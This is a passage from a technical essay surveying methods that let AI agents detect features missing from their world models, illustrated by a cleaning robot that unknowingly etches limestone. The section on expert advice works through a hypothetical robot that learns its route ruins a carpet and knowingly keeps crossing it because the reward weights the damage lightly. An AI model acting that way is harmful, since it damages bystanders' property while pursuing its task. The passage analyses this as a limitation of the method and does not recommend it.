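Other methods change more than single numbers. *Adaptation from Sparse Observations through Detection and Correction of Model Anomalies* (Mendoza, 2015) presents an algorithm for football-playing robots that searches for conditions under which the model fails. It pools observations, finds regions of the feature space where the outcomes are jointly very unlikely under the existing model, and fits a separate model to each region. If the owners had laid limestone on only ten of the forty squares, such an algorithm might discover that the robot is slow on those ten. Position would then stand in for the missing feature, although the robot would still have no variable for stone or damage. This works only while a represented feature correlates with the missing one.

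*Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) presents FoolMeTwice, a goal-driven autonomy agent that learns new rules about what can happen. It tries to explain everything it has observed in terms of its own actions, known events and facts it may have missed at the start. If it finds no consistent explanation, it inserts an unknown event where the contradiction arises. To keep the agent from doing this too readily, the search for the best explanation applies a penalty of 10 points for an unknown event and 1 for most other revisions. FoolMeTwice then compares the states that could have triggered the event with states that did not, and writes a rule for it.

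Molineaux and Aha illustrate this with a scene from *The Princess Bride*, in which Buttercup suddenly sinks into the ground. The agent learns that she sinks when she is at a sandy location. In simulated navigation tasks, learning such rules made the agent's plans significantly more efficient to carry out. But the agent could express the rule about Buttercup only because its model already had predicates for sinking and for sandy locations. FoolMeTwice can add an event, but it must describe the event with existing features.

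Coltrane, a more recent system (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025), does not rely on designers to anticipate which parts of its model might need repair. It models how the world changes with a set of ordinary computer programs, and it searches for probable modifications to those programs that would explain new observations. In an external evaluation and the developers' own demonstrations, Coltrane regained the performance it had before the change and sometimes exceeded it. Modifying a program can alter the form of a rule as well as the numbers in it. However, the abstract describes only changes to existing transition programs and does not mention new state variables, so Coltrane's success is evidence that a system can repair its rules flexibly, not that it can discover new features.

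### Building a new feature from mixed outcomes

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) presents a system that does add features, and tests it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal from the screen. The games involve no chance, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. If an action has different results in what looks like the same situation, the description of the situation must be incomplete or wrong.

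In one of OPINE-World's simplified examples, the system tells a player to move right ten times, and the player moves six times and stays put four times. The system scores the uncertainty of these results by adding one to each count and calculating the entropy, a measure of unpredictability that here runs from 0 to 1. The probabilities are 7/12 and 5/12, so the entropy is 0.98. A language model then proposes a new property, written as a short program, that might separate the cases. A suitable one is whether a wall is directly to the player's right. This property puts the six moves in one group and the four failures in another, which lowers the average uncertainty to 0.59. More observations would lower it further. The system accepts a proposed property if it sorts past observations into at least two groups, each with at least two observations and one outcome that accounts for at least 90 percent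 of them.

OPINE-World also uses these scores to decide what to try next, favouring objects and actions with sparse or mixed results. On the 25 public games, it raised the score of the language model Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5 to 78.4 percent. The scale compares the number of actions taken with the number people need. In late July 2026, only one system on the benchmark's community leaderboard scored higher, at 85.1 percent, and it used a stronger language model. Without the component that tracks uncertainty, OPINE-World's score fell to 58.2 percent, and it completed 12 games instead of 20. In several of the failures, this version repeated familiar sequences and never tried the interaction that would have exposed a missing rule.

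This is the best evidence that an agent can use contradictions to extend its own vocabulary. The new features are limited, though, to functions of what the screen shows or has shown. In the corridor, the method could help a robot whose camera photographs the dull patches but whose software discards them. A robot with no suitable sensor could still build a feature from its history, such as the number of times it has scrubbed a square, and find that it predicts how much the wheels slip. This feature would track the etching quite well, but the robot would treat it as a cause of delay, and nothing in the data would mark it as damage.

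Inferring a missing feature from mixed outcomes also requires that the outcomes not depend on chance. The cleaning robot's travel time varied from night to night on the old tiles, so a mix of fast and slow runs doesn't show that a feature is missing, and the robot must again average over 35 runs. Courtis and colleagues restrict their claims to deterministic environments and give no guarantee for states the agent has not visited. Even in deterministic environments, mixed outcomes can have other causes, such as grouping two kinds of object under one type or losing track of which object is which. An agent can experiment freely in a game, but on a real floor every trial with the detergent does more harm.

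### Asking an expert about contradictions

When an agent's own observations do not identify the missing feature, someone else may be able to name it. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that uses contradictions to decide when to ask. *Unawareness* means lacking a concept, as opposed to being uncertain whether something is true. In one example, a system prescribes a drug and a pharmacologist objects because the patient carries a newly discovered gene that makes the drug harmful. The system had no variable for the gene, so it could not represent uncertainty about whether the patient had it.

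Their agent starts without some of the variables and actions that matter. It cannot observe a variable or perform an action until it becomes aware of it. An expert who knows the whole problem, cooperates fully and never makes mistakes gives it occasional advice. The process works as follows:

1. The agent acts, records the results and updates its model.
2. The expert interrupts only if enough time has passed since the last advice, a better action was available, and the agent is performing badly. Usually this means that its estimated loss, compared with the best possible policy, exceeds the expert's tolerance, β.
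3. The expert tells the agent that a particular action would have been better in the last step. If the action is new to the agent, the agent adds it to its model.
4. The expert does not describe the situation in full, which could mean listing dozens of unfamiliar variables. The agent therefore assumes that the advice applies to every state that looks the same.
5. If two pieces of advice conflict under this assumption, the agent asks which variable had different values on the two occasions. The expert names one.
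6. The agent also tries to fit a reward function to its record. Rewards in this setting depend only on the state and involve no chance, so if states that look identical have given different rewards, no function fits. The agent then asks for a variable that affects the reward and that its reward function leaves out.

Suppose an agent has no variable for rain. One day the expert tells it that fetching an umbrella would have been better than leaving at once, and another day the expert says the opposite. The agent cannot reconcile the two statements, so it asks what was different and learns about rain.

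After learning of a new variable, the agent has to add it to a model built without it. The agent has no record of the variable's past values, so it discards its old counts, but it turns its old conclusions into the new model's starting assumptions. In the experiments, the agent initially gave a 10 percent probability to the new variable influencing any given existing one.

Innes and Lascarides tested the agent on two standard problems. In Coffee-Robot, a robot buys coffee for its owner and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. The full problem has six variables and four actions, but the agent began with only one variable, whether the owner has coffee, and one action, moving. In Factory, which has 14 variables and 14 actions, an agent must shape, paint and join parts. It began with one variable and four actions. The agent learned to behave optimally in both problems, and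 did so faster than a version that restarted from scratch after every discovery.

The results also depended on how tolerant the expert was. In Coffee-Robot, an agent with a very tolerant expert typically never found out that it could fetch an umbrella. It had learned to deliver the coffee well enough, and staying dry added only a little to its reward, so the expert did not mention the umbrella.

This agent can add features, including ones it could not compute from its past observations. But while conflicting advice and impossible reward functions make it ask about variables, failed predictions about the next state do not. It treats state changes as probabilistic, so a surprising one only alters its estimates. A cleaning robot of this design would respond to slipping wheels much as HYDRA would, by expecting longer runs.

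### A harm that the reward leaves out

Innes and Lascarides prove that their agent's long-run loss settles within the expert's tolerance, whatever the agent was unaware of at the start. Their proof (Theorem 1) assumes that for every variable in the true problem, there are two states that differ only in that variable and have different optimal actions. The theorem therefore covers variables that affect which action is optimal under the reward function.

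Adding a carpet to the Coffee-Robot problem shows what this condition means for side effects. Suppose the shortest way back from the café takes three steps and crosses a carpet, which the robot's wet wheels ruin. A detour around the carpet takes four steps. Every trip starts with an intact carpet, and the robot has no variable for carpet damage. A delivery earns 1 point if the carpet is intact and 1 − d if it is ruined, where d is the weight the reward gives to the damage. Each step of delay multiplies the value of the delivery by 0.8, the discount Innes and Lascarides used. To keep the arithmetic simple, there is no penalty for getting wet.

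```
value of crossing = 0.8³ × (1 − d) = 0.512 × (1 − d)
value of detour   = 0.8⁴           = 0.410
```

Crossing is the better choice when d is below 0.2. The table shows what happens for different weights when the expert's tolerance is 0.1, the default in the experiments.

| Weight of the damage, d | Optimal route | Do rewards conflict? | Loss from always crossing | Does the expert object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
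| 0 | Across the carpet | No | 0 | No |
| 0.1 | Across the carpet | Yes | 0 | No |
| 0.3 | Detour | Yes | 0.05 | No |
| 0.5 | Detour | Yes | 0.15 | Yes |

The physical damage is the same in every row. When d is 0, the robot ruins the carpet on every trip, receives the full reward, and never has a reason to ask a question. Its loss is zero, so it does as well as the theorem could guarantee. The theorem's condition fails for the carpet variable, because the best route is the same whether or not the carpet is already damaged.

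When d is 0.1, the robot discovers the damage. It acts at random 10 percent of the time, so it sometimes takes the detour and gets a higher reward for what looks like the same delivery. It asks why, and the expert identifies the carpet as the reason. Crossing the carpet is still optimal, so the robot knowingly keeps ruining it. The carpet variable changes the best route only when d exceeds 0.2. Even at 0.3, the expert doesn't mention the carpet unless asked, and the robot learns of the damage only because the reward reflects it.

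A person might object to a ruined carpet even if the reward function ignores it. Innes and Lascarides do not model this, because their expert judges every action by the true reward function. In both cases, the contradiction that prompts the question arises because someone counted the harm, in the reward or in the advice. The method therefore finds a negative side effect only if the true reward or the expert's judgement covers more than the designers wrote down.

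### Searching without a specific contradiction

An agent could also search for what it is missing without waiting for a contradiction. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) study this kind of search for missing actions. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of choice under uncertainty, with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Halpern and colleagues add an action, *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action the agent did not know it had. They compare exploring to a new video game player trying the buttons, or a mathematician looking for a new proof technique.

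The central quantity is the discovery probability D(j, t), the chance that the t-th attempt at exploring succeeds given that the earlier attempts have failed and j actions remain undiscovered. It can rise with t, as when someone feeling for the power button on a phone eliminates one spot after another. It can also fall, as when each failed attempt to find a proof makes it less likely that one exists.

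Suppose exactly one useful action is missing and D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, and so on. The chance that t attempts all fail is

```
(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))
```

This is always greater than 1/2. The agent may know that the action exists and exactly how much reward it would bring, yet still have less than an even chance of ever finding it.

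| Chance of success on attempt t | Chance of no discovery after 99 attempts | Chance of no discovery, ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | 50.5 percent | 50 percent |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1 percent | 0 |
| 5 percent every time | 0.6 percent | 0 |

Whether an agent can learn to behave almost optimally depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) and so on. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, then in general no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour while valuable actions remain undiscovered. If the sum is infinite, Halpern and colleagues' URMAX algorithm can learn to behave almost optimally, in a time that depends on how fast the sum grows. When the chance of discovery is constant, the time needed is polynomial in the size of the problem and the required accuracy. When the sum grows extremely slowly, the time can be exponential.

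URMAX explores each state a number of times calculated from D and then stops. The framework covers missing actions but not missing features. Halpern and colleagues say that unknown states cause no major problems, because an agent that reaches a new state can handle it with standard techniques. That is true if the agent can tell that the state is new. The cleaning robot cannot, because it represents etched and intact limestone as the same state.

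The result about sums still suggests how a search for missing features could fail. If a feature leaves no trace, the chance of discovering it from the robot's own data is zero on every attempt, so the sum is also zero. If the trace is faint, the robot will eventually discover the feature if it keeps searching, but more damage will occur in the meantime. URMAX also needs D as an input, which a designer can estimate for buttons on a controller by counting the possible combinations, but not for features that nobody has thought of, because there is no list of them to count.

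## The reply that richer learned representations close the gap

The cleaning robot tracks four kinds of feature because its designers specified four. Many current AI systems instead learn their own features, often thousands of them, from raw images and text, so nobody has to foresee each one. If learned features cover nearly everything that matters, the failure to detect untracked changes is a defect of small, hand-written vocabularies, and better training will remove it.

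A learned representation has no named variables. A neural network summarises its input as a list of numbers, and a property of the world counts as represented if those numbers vary with it. The total variation bound still applies, and it makes the reply precise. Summarising data never makes two situations easier to tell apart, so

```
TV(represented histories) ≤ TV(raw sensor records)
```

Suppose the robot has a camera, and the distance between a month of photographs of intact limestone and a month of photographs of etched limestone is 0.6. If the software reduces every photograph to "clean" or "dirty", and the labels come out the same on both floors, the distance falls to 0. A detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate then catches the etching 5 percent of the time from the labels, but up to 65 percent of the time from the photographs. A better representation could recover all of that difference,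 but it could not raise the limit above 65 percent.

Current models do extract a great deal from pictures. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can judge where objects stand after something has moved. On questions about relations, such as which of two objects is closer, people were right 87 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 94 percent. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another one, people were right 71 percent of the time and Astra 86 percent. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only a rough one. Still, the models had no built-in geometry, and people often missed the effect of the movement. When the movement changed which object was in front, every wrong answer people gave was the one that had been right before.

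### Novelty detection with a learned world model

A *world model* is a network that predicts an agent's next observation from its history and the action it takes. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses one for expectation-based detection. Most of the paper's experiments use DreamerV2, which compresses each image x into a code z and keeps a running summary h of the agent's history. At every step, DreamerV2 produces two probability distributions over the code. The *prediction*, p(z | h), uses only the history, and the *reading*, p(z | h, x), also uses the new image.

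The discrepancy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which is zero when they agree and grows as the prediction gives less probability to what the image shows.

Detectors of this kind usually need a threshold that someone has tuned, which requires a guess about how large future novelties will be. Zollicoffer and colleagues calculate the threshold from the model itself by also running it with an empty history. The agent raises an alarm when

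```
KL(reading, prediction) > KL(reading, blind guess) − KL(reading, image alone)
```

The blind guess uses neither the history nor the image, and "image alone" uses the image without the history. Suppose that in a familiar room the blind guess is 10 units away from the reading and the image alone is 3 units away. The threshold is the difference, 7, and a good prediction might be 1 unit away, so there is no alarm. Then a door disappears. The model now interprets the image poorly without the history, so the image alone is 8 units away and the threshold drops to 2. The prediction is now 6 units away, which is above the threshold, so the agent raises an alarm. If the image alone does worse than the blind guess, the threshold is negative and an alarm is certain, because the prediction's distance is a KL divergence, which is never below zero.

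Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in normal environments and then ran each one for 300 episodes in altered versions, without retraining. They used MiniGrid (a simple world of rooms and doors), several Atari games, and the DeepMind Control Suite (which simulates moving bodies). The table shows selected results. On the accuracy scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from normal observations.

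| Environment | Change | Accuracy | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | The door is gone | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| MiniGrid | Lava appears | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Atari Freeway | Cars become invisible | 0.99 or more | 0.01 or less |
| Atari Seaquest | The submarine has unlimited oxygen | 0.99 or more | 0.01 or less |
| Atari Boxing | The boxer has one arm | 0.71 | 52.6 |
| Control Suite, walker | More friction | 0.99 or more | 5.9 |
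| Control Suite, cart and pole | More damping | 0.77 | 25.0 |
| Control Suite, four-legged robot | More damping | 0.51 | 112.9 |

In unchanged environments, the false-alarm rate was at most 1 percent. A rival method with tuned thresholds had false-alarm rates of 17 to 43 percent on the Atari games. It was often faster in the Control Suite, but its false-alarm rate reached 68 percent in one environment there.

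The Seaquest result is the best evidence for the reply. Unlimited oxygen can only make the game easier, so an agent that detects novelty only through a drop in its score would never notice it. The world model detected the change almost immediately because it predicts the whole screen, including parts that don't affect the next move.

The four-legged robot shows the limits of the method. No camera image directly shows *damping*, the resistance to movement in the joints. The same kind of change was fairly easy to detect in the cart and pole, but all three methods that Zollicoffer and colleagues compared scored between 0.41 and 0.51 on the four-legged robot. If the 1 percent false-alarm rate is per step, chance alone could produce an alarm about every 100 steps, so an alarm after 113 steps is weak evidence that the method detected anything.

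The agent's habits also affect what its world model treats as normal. In MiniGrid, an agent that had learned to walk from left to right through a door had almost never seen the back of the door. When Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal and let the agent approach from the other side, the detector flagged the back of the door instead of the fake goal. Its accuracy was 0.49, and rose to 0.91 after training from both sides.

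Etching is a harder case than any of these. Zollicoffer and colleagues define novelties as sudden changes, but the detergent dulls the floor a little each night. The first photographs of every run would already show the floor's current state, and a prediction based on them could match the rest of the run. Training also does little to make the network encode faint marks. DreamerV2 learns partly by reproducing images. If a dull patch covers 2 percent of an image and is darker by 5 percent of the brightness range, it changes the average pixel by only 0.1 percent of that range, so leaving it out would barely increase the training error.

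### Detecting the absence of the familiar

How learned features respond to something new is clearest in image classifiers, which researchers have studied for longer. A classifier computes a list of feature values zⱼ from a picture and gives each class k a score:

```
score(k) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ × zⱼ
```

The weights wₖⱼ reflect how strongly each feature indicates each class. A simple and effective novelty detector raises an alarm when the highest score is low. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that this works mainly because pictures of new things lack familiar features. The network has no features for what is new about them.

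For example, suppose the class "dog" has a weight of 2 for fur and 1 for a tail, and the alarm threshold is 4. The network has never been trained on hoverboards.

| Picture | Fur | Tail | Dog score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 3 | 2 | 8 | No |
| A hoverboard | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A dog beside a hoverboard | 3 | 2 | 8 | No |

A picture of the hoverboard alone raises an alarm because it contains no dog. Adding the hoverboard to a picture of a dog does not change the score.

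In one test of the hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then showed it pictures from all ten. Pictures from the known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for pictures from the new classes.

In a second experiment, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and held out seven others. To separate features that respond to an object from those that respond to its background, they blurred the object in each picture and recorded which feature values changed. They then measured how much each type of feature lowered the score for each of 857 pictures of new objects. Features that respond to the presence of a familiar object accounted for nearly all the variation. For the picture with the strongest novelty signal, the loss of these features lowered the score by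 6.2 points. Features that normally signal the absence of something lowered it by 1.1, and the remaining features by less than 0.2.

They also made three predictions, all of which held:

- A detector that uses only the features relevant to a class should beat one that looks for outliers among all the features. It did on all five data sets, for example by 0.88 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, where 0.5 is guessing.
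- Hiding a familiar object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects cut accuracy from 0.67 to 0.54.
- Training on extra classes should improve detection, even if the extra classes are neither the known ones nor the new ones. Adding 80 classes to a set of 10 raised accuracy from 0.76 to 0.89.

The third result favours the reply, because broader training helped. But pictures of new classes still activated fewer features than pictures of known ones, so the network was still detecting an absence. Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised seeing only vertical lines were almost blind to horizontal ones.

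The hypothesis predicts that a new object will consistently go undetected when the picture also contains a familiar one, because the familiar object keeps the score high. Dietterich and Guyer did not test this prediction, but it matters for side effects, because damage usually leaves most of a scene intact. A scratched wall, for example, still has nearly all the features of a wall. A related problem arises when new things closely resemble familiar ones, as etched limestone resembles limestone. A network tends to classify such things as familiar with high confidence, which Lang (2024) calls the familiarity trap in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*.

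These experiments show that a network can have a large learned vocabulary, perform well on standard tests of novelty detection, and still contain no feature for what is new. They concern classifiers, so they do not show that world models have the same weakness. A world model that must reproduce the whole image is more likely to encode a hoverboard.

### Why more features can make detection harder

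Making a network's features more expressive can also make a detector less sensitive to anomalies. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, cite theoretical and experimental work by Reiss and colleagues that found this trade-off.

A simple calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose a detector measures how far each of d independent features is from its normal value, in standard deviations, and adds up the squares. On normal data the total averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). If a change shifts one feature by δ standard deviations, the average total rises by δ². For the average to rise by three of the total's standard deviations, the shift must be

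```
δ = √(3 × √(2d))
```

With 4 features, a shift of 2.9 in one of them is large enough to detect. The shift must be 6.5 with 100 features and 20.6 with 10,000, because ordinary variation in the other features hides the one that changed. A detector that monitored only the changed feature would find the shift easily, but someone or something would have to know which feature to monitor.

### Using what the network leaves unexplained

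Sivaprasad and Fritz try to detect new features directly, by measuring how much of a picture the network fails to use. They build their detector from B-cos networks, which have a useful property: for any one picture, the whole network is equivalent to a single linear map, and this map shows how each part of the picture contributed to the output. If the map lines up with the picture, the network has accounted for most of what is there. The novelty score is

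```
novelty = 1 − cos(angle between the map and the picture)
```

The score is 0 for perfect alignment and 0.5 for an angle of 60 degrees. Sivaprasad and Fritz weight this score and add it to an ordinary familiarity-based score, which measures how far the picture's features are from those of the two most similar normal examples. A hoverboard beside a dog would leave part of the picture unexplained, which should raise the combined score even though the dog looks familiar.

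The table compares the combined method with two earlier ones. FITYMI relies on familiar features of the whole picture, and PatchCore compares small patches with stored patches from normal pictures. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| Test | FITYMI | Combined method | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes that closely resemble the known one | 89.4 | 91.1 | 67.2 |
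| Small defects in photographs (MVTec) | 86.4 | 89.3 | 99.1 |
| Cars | 90.8 | 90.5 | 78.3 |

Sivaprasad and Fritz also report up to 40 percent fewer missed anomalies, but elsewhere they describe the same figure as a reduction in false alarms, and they chose the thresholds in hindsight. The scores in the table are safer evidence. They show modest gains, and the best method depends on the kind of novelty. PatchCore is nearly perfect on small defects, the test most like floor damage, but by far the worst on new classes. A designer who expected etching could choose PatchCore, but that designer would already have thought of the missing feature.

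A second repair looks for information that the network computes and then discards. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) starts from the way a classifier's weights suppress features. To recognise dogs, a network gives near-zero weight to features that help it recognise cars. An unfamiliar object may produce very unusual values in those features, but multiplying them by the small weights removes most of the evidence before the network adds up the score.

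COSTARR works on a network that has already been trained:

1. It takes the feature values before the weights apply, F, and the same values after multiplication by the weights of the highest-scoring class, H.
2. It joins F and H into one long list and compares it with the average list for correctly classified training pictures of that class. The comparison gives a similarity between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies the similarity by the highest class score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A low result means that the picture is probably unfamiliar or misclassified.

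For one class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the ordinary scores were almost the same on average for known pictures (8.96) and unknown ones (8.14). The COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37. COSTARR had the highest accuracy in all 20 combinations of five networks and four sets of unknown pictures. Rabinowitz and colleagues set the alarm threshold beforehand on separate data, as an engineer would have to.

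The improvement is consistent but often small. With Hiera-H, the strongest of the five networks, accuracy rose from 75.8 to 78.8 percent on a set of unknown pictures that researchers had checked for overlap with the known classes, so COSTARR still got about one picture in five wrong. The suppressed features mattered much more in some networks than in others. Adding them to the weighted features raised one measure of performance from 0.43 to 0.77 in ResNet-50, an older network, but left it at about 0.85 in Hiera-H.

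COSTARR uses features that the network already computes but gives almost no weight, while Sivaprasad and Fritz's method can respond to parts of the image for which the network has no useful feature.

### What current models still fail to see

The networks in these experiments are much weaker than the best vision models of 2026, but current models have blind spots too. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 basic visual abilities. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, eight models had each tried 2,876 questions three times, and all eight had failed 16 percent of the questions on every attempt. The share was 62 percent for counting, 37 percent for recognising the content of text and 25 percent for recognising contours. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in most of the abilities, but a model that performed worse overall beat it on colour perception. General ability is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can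 detect a particular property, such as a slight loss of shine.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 wrong answers that models gave on a test of intuitive visual reasoning. Perception errors accounted for 53 percent, and the most common single error, at 21 percent, was missing a decisive visual cue. When five or more models got a task wrong, typically 80 percent of the failures had the same cause. Using a second model to check the first would therefore remove fewer errors than if their mistakes were independent.

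These benchmarks probably overstate what an agent would notice at work, because their questions specify what to look for. A robot scrubbing a corridor receives no question about the floor's shine, so its model may never examine the shine, even if it would answer such a question correctly.

### What prompts a system to add a feature

Two systems from 2026 use large pretrained models to add missing predicates to a robot's planning model. In both, the pretrained model can describe far more than the planning model contains, so the key factor is when the system consults the pretrained model.

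*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HUME, which starts from the instruction. Asked to serve a hot veggie burger at a desk, HUME translates the request into a logical goal with the predicates burger, veggie, hot, desk and at. It compares these with its model and might find that the model has no predicates for "veggie" and "hot". A language model then proposes hypotheses, such as where a burger might be or which button heats food, along with the conditions for checking each one. HUME treats the hypotheses as uncertain, and a high penalty for relying on unverified ones leads it to plan actions to check them. In one demonstration, a robot assumed that a microwave button added 10 seconds, observed that it added 5, and corrected its model.

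Xiao and colleagues tested HUME in simulation and on a robot in a real home. In a simulated world of blocks and machines with unknown effects, planners that could not expand their models consistently failed, and planners that treated new hypotheses as uncertain did better than those that took them as facts. But HUME requires the instruction to name every missing concept, which Xiao and colleagues list as a limitation. If HUME were told to clean a corridor, it would already have every predicate it needs. It could add a predicate for dullness and use a vision model to check the floor only if the instruction also said not to dull the stone, even though the robot's perception would be the same in either case.

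*SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on failures. A vision-language model builds a planning model from what it sees and proposes a plan. SCOPE checks the plan for logical errors, such as an action whose preconditions do not hold, then carries it out. If either step fails, it revises the plan, the model or both. For example, a failed grasp can reveal that an object is not graspable. SCOPE can also explore before it plans, which may add features without a failure, but this exploration serves the task.

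In tests on two household simulators where new requirements kept appearing, a standard planner using SCOPE's models found a valid plan in 89 to 96 percent of tasks. Those models contained only 52 to 69 percent of the predicates that the benchmarks or experts had marked as relevant to the task, and the marked predicates did not include features that matter only to bystanders. A model can therefore support successful plans while lacking about a third to a half of the task-relevant features.

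SCOPE's memory strengthens this bias towards success. It gives a stored lesson more weight if the lesson fixes a failure or delays the first one, and less weight otherwise. Zhan and colleagues also count fewer changes to the model as an improvement. SCOPE averaged 0.9 updates with this memory, compared with 3.9 when it stored raw experience. These choices are sensible for an agent that has to complete household tasks, but a lesson about etched stone would fix no failure, so its weight would gradually fall.

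When a task is going well, nothing regularly leads either system to propose a feature that the task does not need. OPINE-World, the game-playing system, needs a contradiction in its data before it proposes one. A world model is the most promising alternative because it can flag any visible change, even one that does not affect the task. That flag could prompt a language model to propose a new predicate, though neither Zhan and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues test this combination.

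### Which missing features this reply recovers

Of the three ways an agent can miss a change, learned representations help most with the one in which its sensors register a feature but its software discards it. A network that works from the robot's photographs can keep the dull patches that a "clean" or "dirty" label leaves out. Training may still not lead the network to encode them, but better training can reduce such omissions, as can methods that measure how much of the input is unexplained.

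Richer learned representations make it more common for a feature to be represented but not monitored. A network with thousands of features contains evidence, unused by any check, about many changes, and COSTARR's gains come from using this kind of evidence. An engineer can use it without adding sensors, but needs some reason to look for it.

A richer representation makes no difference for features that no sensor registers. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) describes rain gauges blocked by dust or debris. A blocked gauge reports zero rainfall, which is also the most common correct reading in most places, so in dry weather its data match a working gauge's. Nearby gauges can expose the fault when they record rain. But the existing methods Tematelewo tested had difficulty when a whole cluster was blocked, as can happen after a dust storm, because the neighbouring gauges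 also reported false zeros.

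## The view that outside observers must supply the missing features

The proof that the robot cannot detect the etching does not apply to a cleaner who can see the dull patches. On this view, an agent with missing features needs someone with a different vocabulary to point out what it cannot detect.

Her report still has to reach the robot in a form it can use. If she stops the robot on square 12, it records that something was wrong when its position was square 12, its battery was at 88 percent and the floor was dirty. It has nowhere to record that the floor was limestone. The main experiments on what agents can learn from such reports date from 2018 to 2023 and mostly used small simulated worlds.

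### Mapping an agent's blind spots

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that learn in a simulator and then act in the real world. Its example is a self-driving car whose simulator had no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car represents traffic with an ambulance in it as ordinary traffic, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the simulator cannot correct this, because the car cannot distinguish the two situations.

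In general, many real states collapse into one simulator state. Let s be a simulator state and π(s) the action the agent has learned to take there. Let A(r, a) equal 1 if action a is unacceptable in the real state r, and 0 if it is acceptable. Then s is a blind spot if

```
A(r, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real state r that maps to s
```

An *oracle*, usually a person, knows the real states and labels the agent's actions as good or bad. One bad label proves that s is a blind spot, but good labels never prove that s is safe, because the oracle may not yet have met the real state in which the action is unacceptable. Suppose 1 in 200 of the situations that the car represents as ordinary traffic include an ambulance. The chance that 100 labels are all good is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61 percent. The oracle must label 598 situations to have a 95 percent chance of giving at least one bad label.

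Labels can also be wrong. If the oracle demonstrates the task instead of judging the agent, the agent counts every difference between their actions as a bad label, although both actions may be acceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues handle these problems in four steps:

1. The agent files each label under the simulator state in which it received it.
2. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, a standard method for combining unreliable labels, estimates which of these states are blind spots. It alternates between estimating how often each kind of state receives bad labels and using those rates to reclassify the states. When the oracle judges the agent's actions directly, the algorithm assumes that safe states never receive bad labels.
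3. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, learns to predict blind spots from the represented features. This extends the estimates to states that nobody has labelled. Blind spots are rare, so the training data repeat them until both classes are equally common, and a separate calibration step corrects for the repetition.
4. While it acts, the agent asks the oracle what to do in every state that the classifier flags.

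One test used Catcher, a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. In the "real" version, some fruit on the right half of the screen is bad and the agent should move away from it, but the agent has no feature for fruit type. The table gives F1 scores for states without labels. An F1 score combines the share of blind spots found with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. A strict oracle accepts only the best action, while a lenient one accepts anything except the worst mistakes.

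| Type of feedback | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of the agent's actions in random states | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| The oracle's own actions in random states | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, with a review of each mismatch | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, without a review | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections while the agent plays | 0.461 | 0.520 |

Feedback in random states works best, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that people do not give feedback that way. Demonstrations miss many blind spots because a good player moves away from bad fruit and never shows the agent what to do when it is under one.

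The other test used FlappyBird, in which a bird flies between pipes. Some pipes are copper, which the agent cannot observe, and flying high near them is dangerous. With a lenient oracle, the results were:

| When the agent asks for help | Share of steps on which it asks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 percent | −316 |
| When flagged, after reviewed demonstrations | 5 percent | −373 |
| When flagged, after unreviewed demonstrations | 23 percent | −186 |
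| When flagged, after corrections | 14 percent | −125 |
| Always | 100 percent | 12.7 |

Corrections closed 58 percent of the gap between never asking and always asking, with only 14 percent as many questions as always asking. But the agent still lost far more than it would have by always asking, and with reviewed demonstrations it scored lower than an agent that never asked. The review had labelled the early part of the flight as safe, so the agent did not ask there and flew high into danger. A designer could lower the threshold for asking, since this classifier gave missed errors and unnecessary questions equal weight.

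### When blind spots do not follow known features

The classifier can extend labels to new states only if blind spots correlate with features the agent already represents. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explicitly assume that they do. For example, a car without a feature for ambulances may still represent the size and colour of vehicles. In Catcher the assumption holds by design, because bad fruit falls only on the right and the agent represents position.

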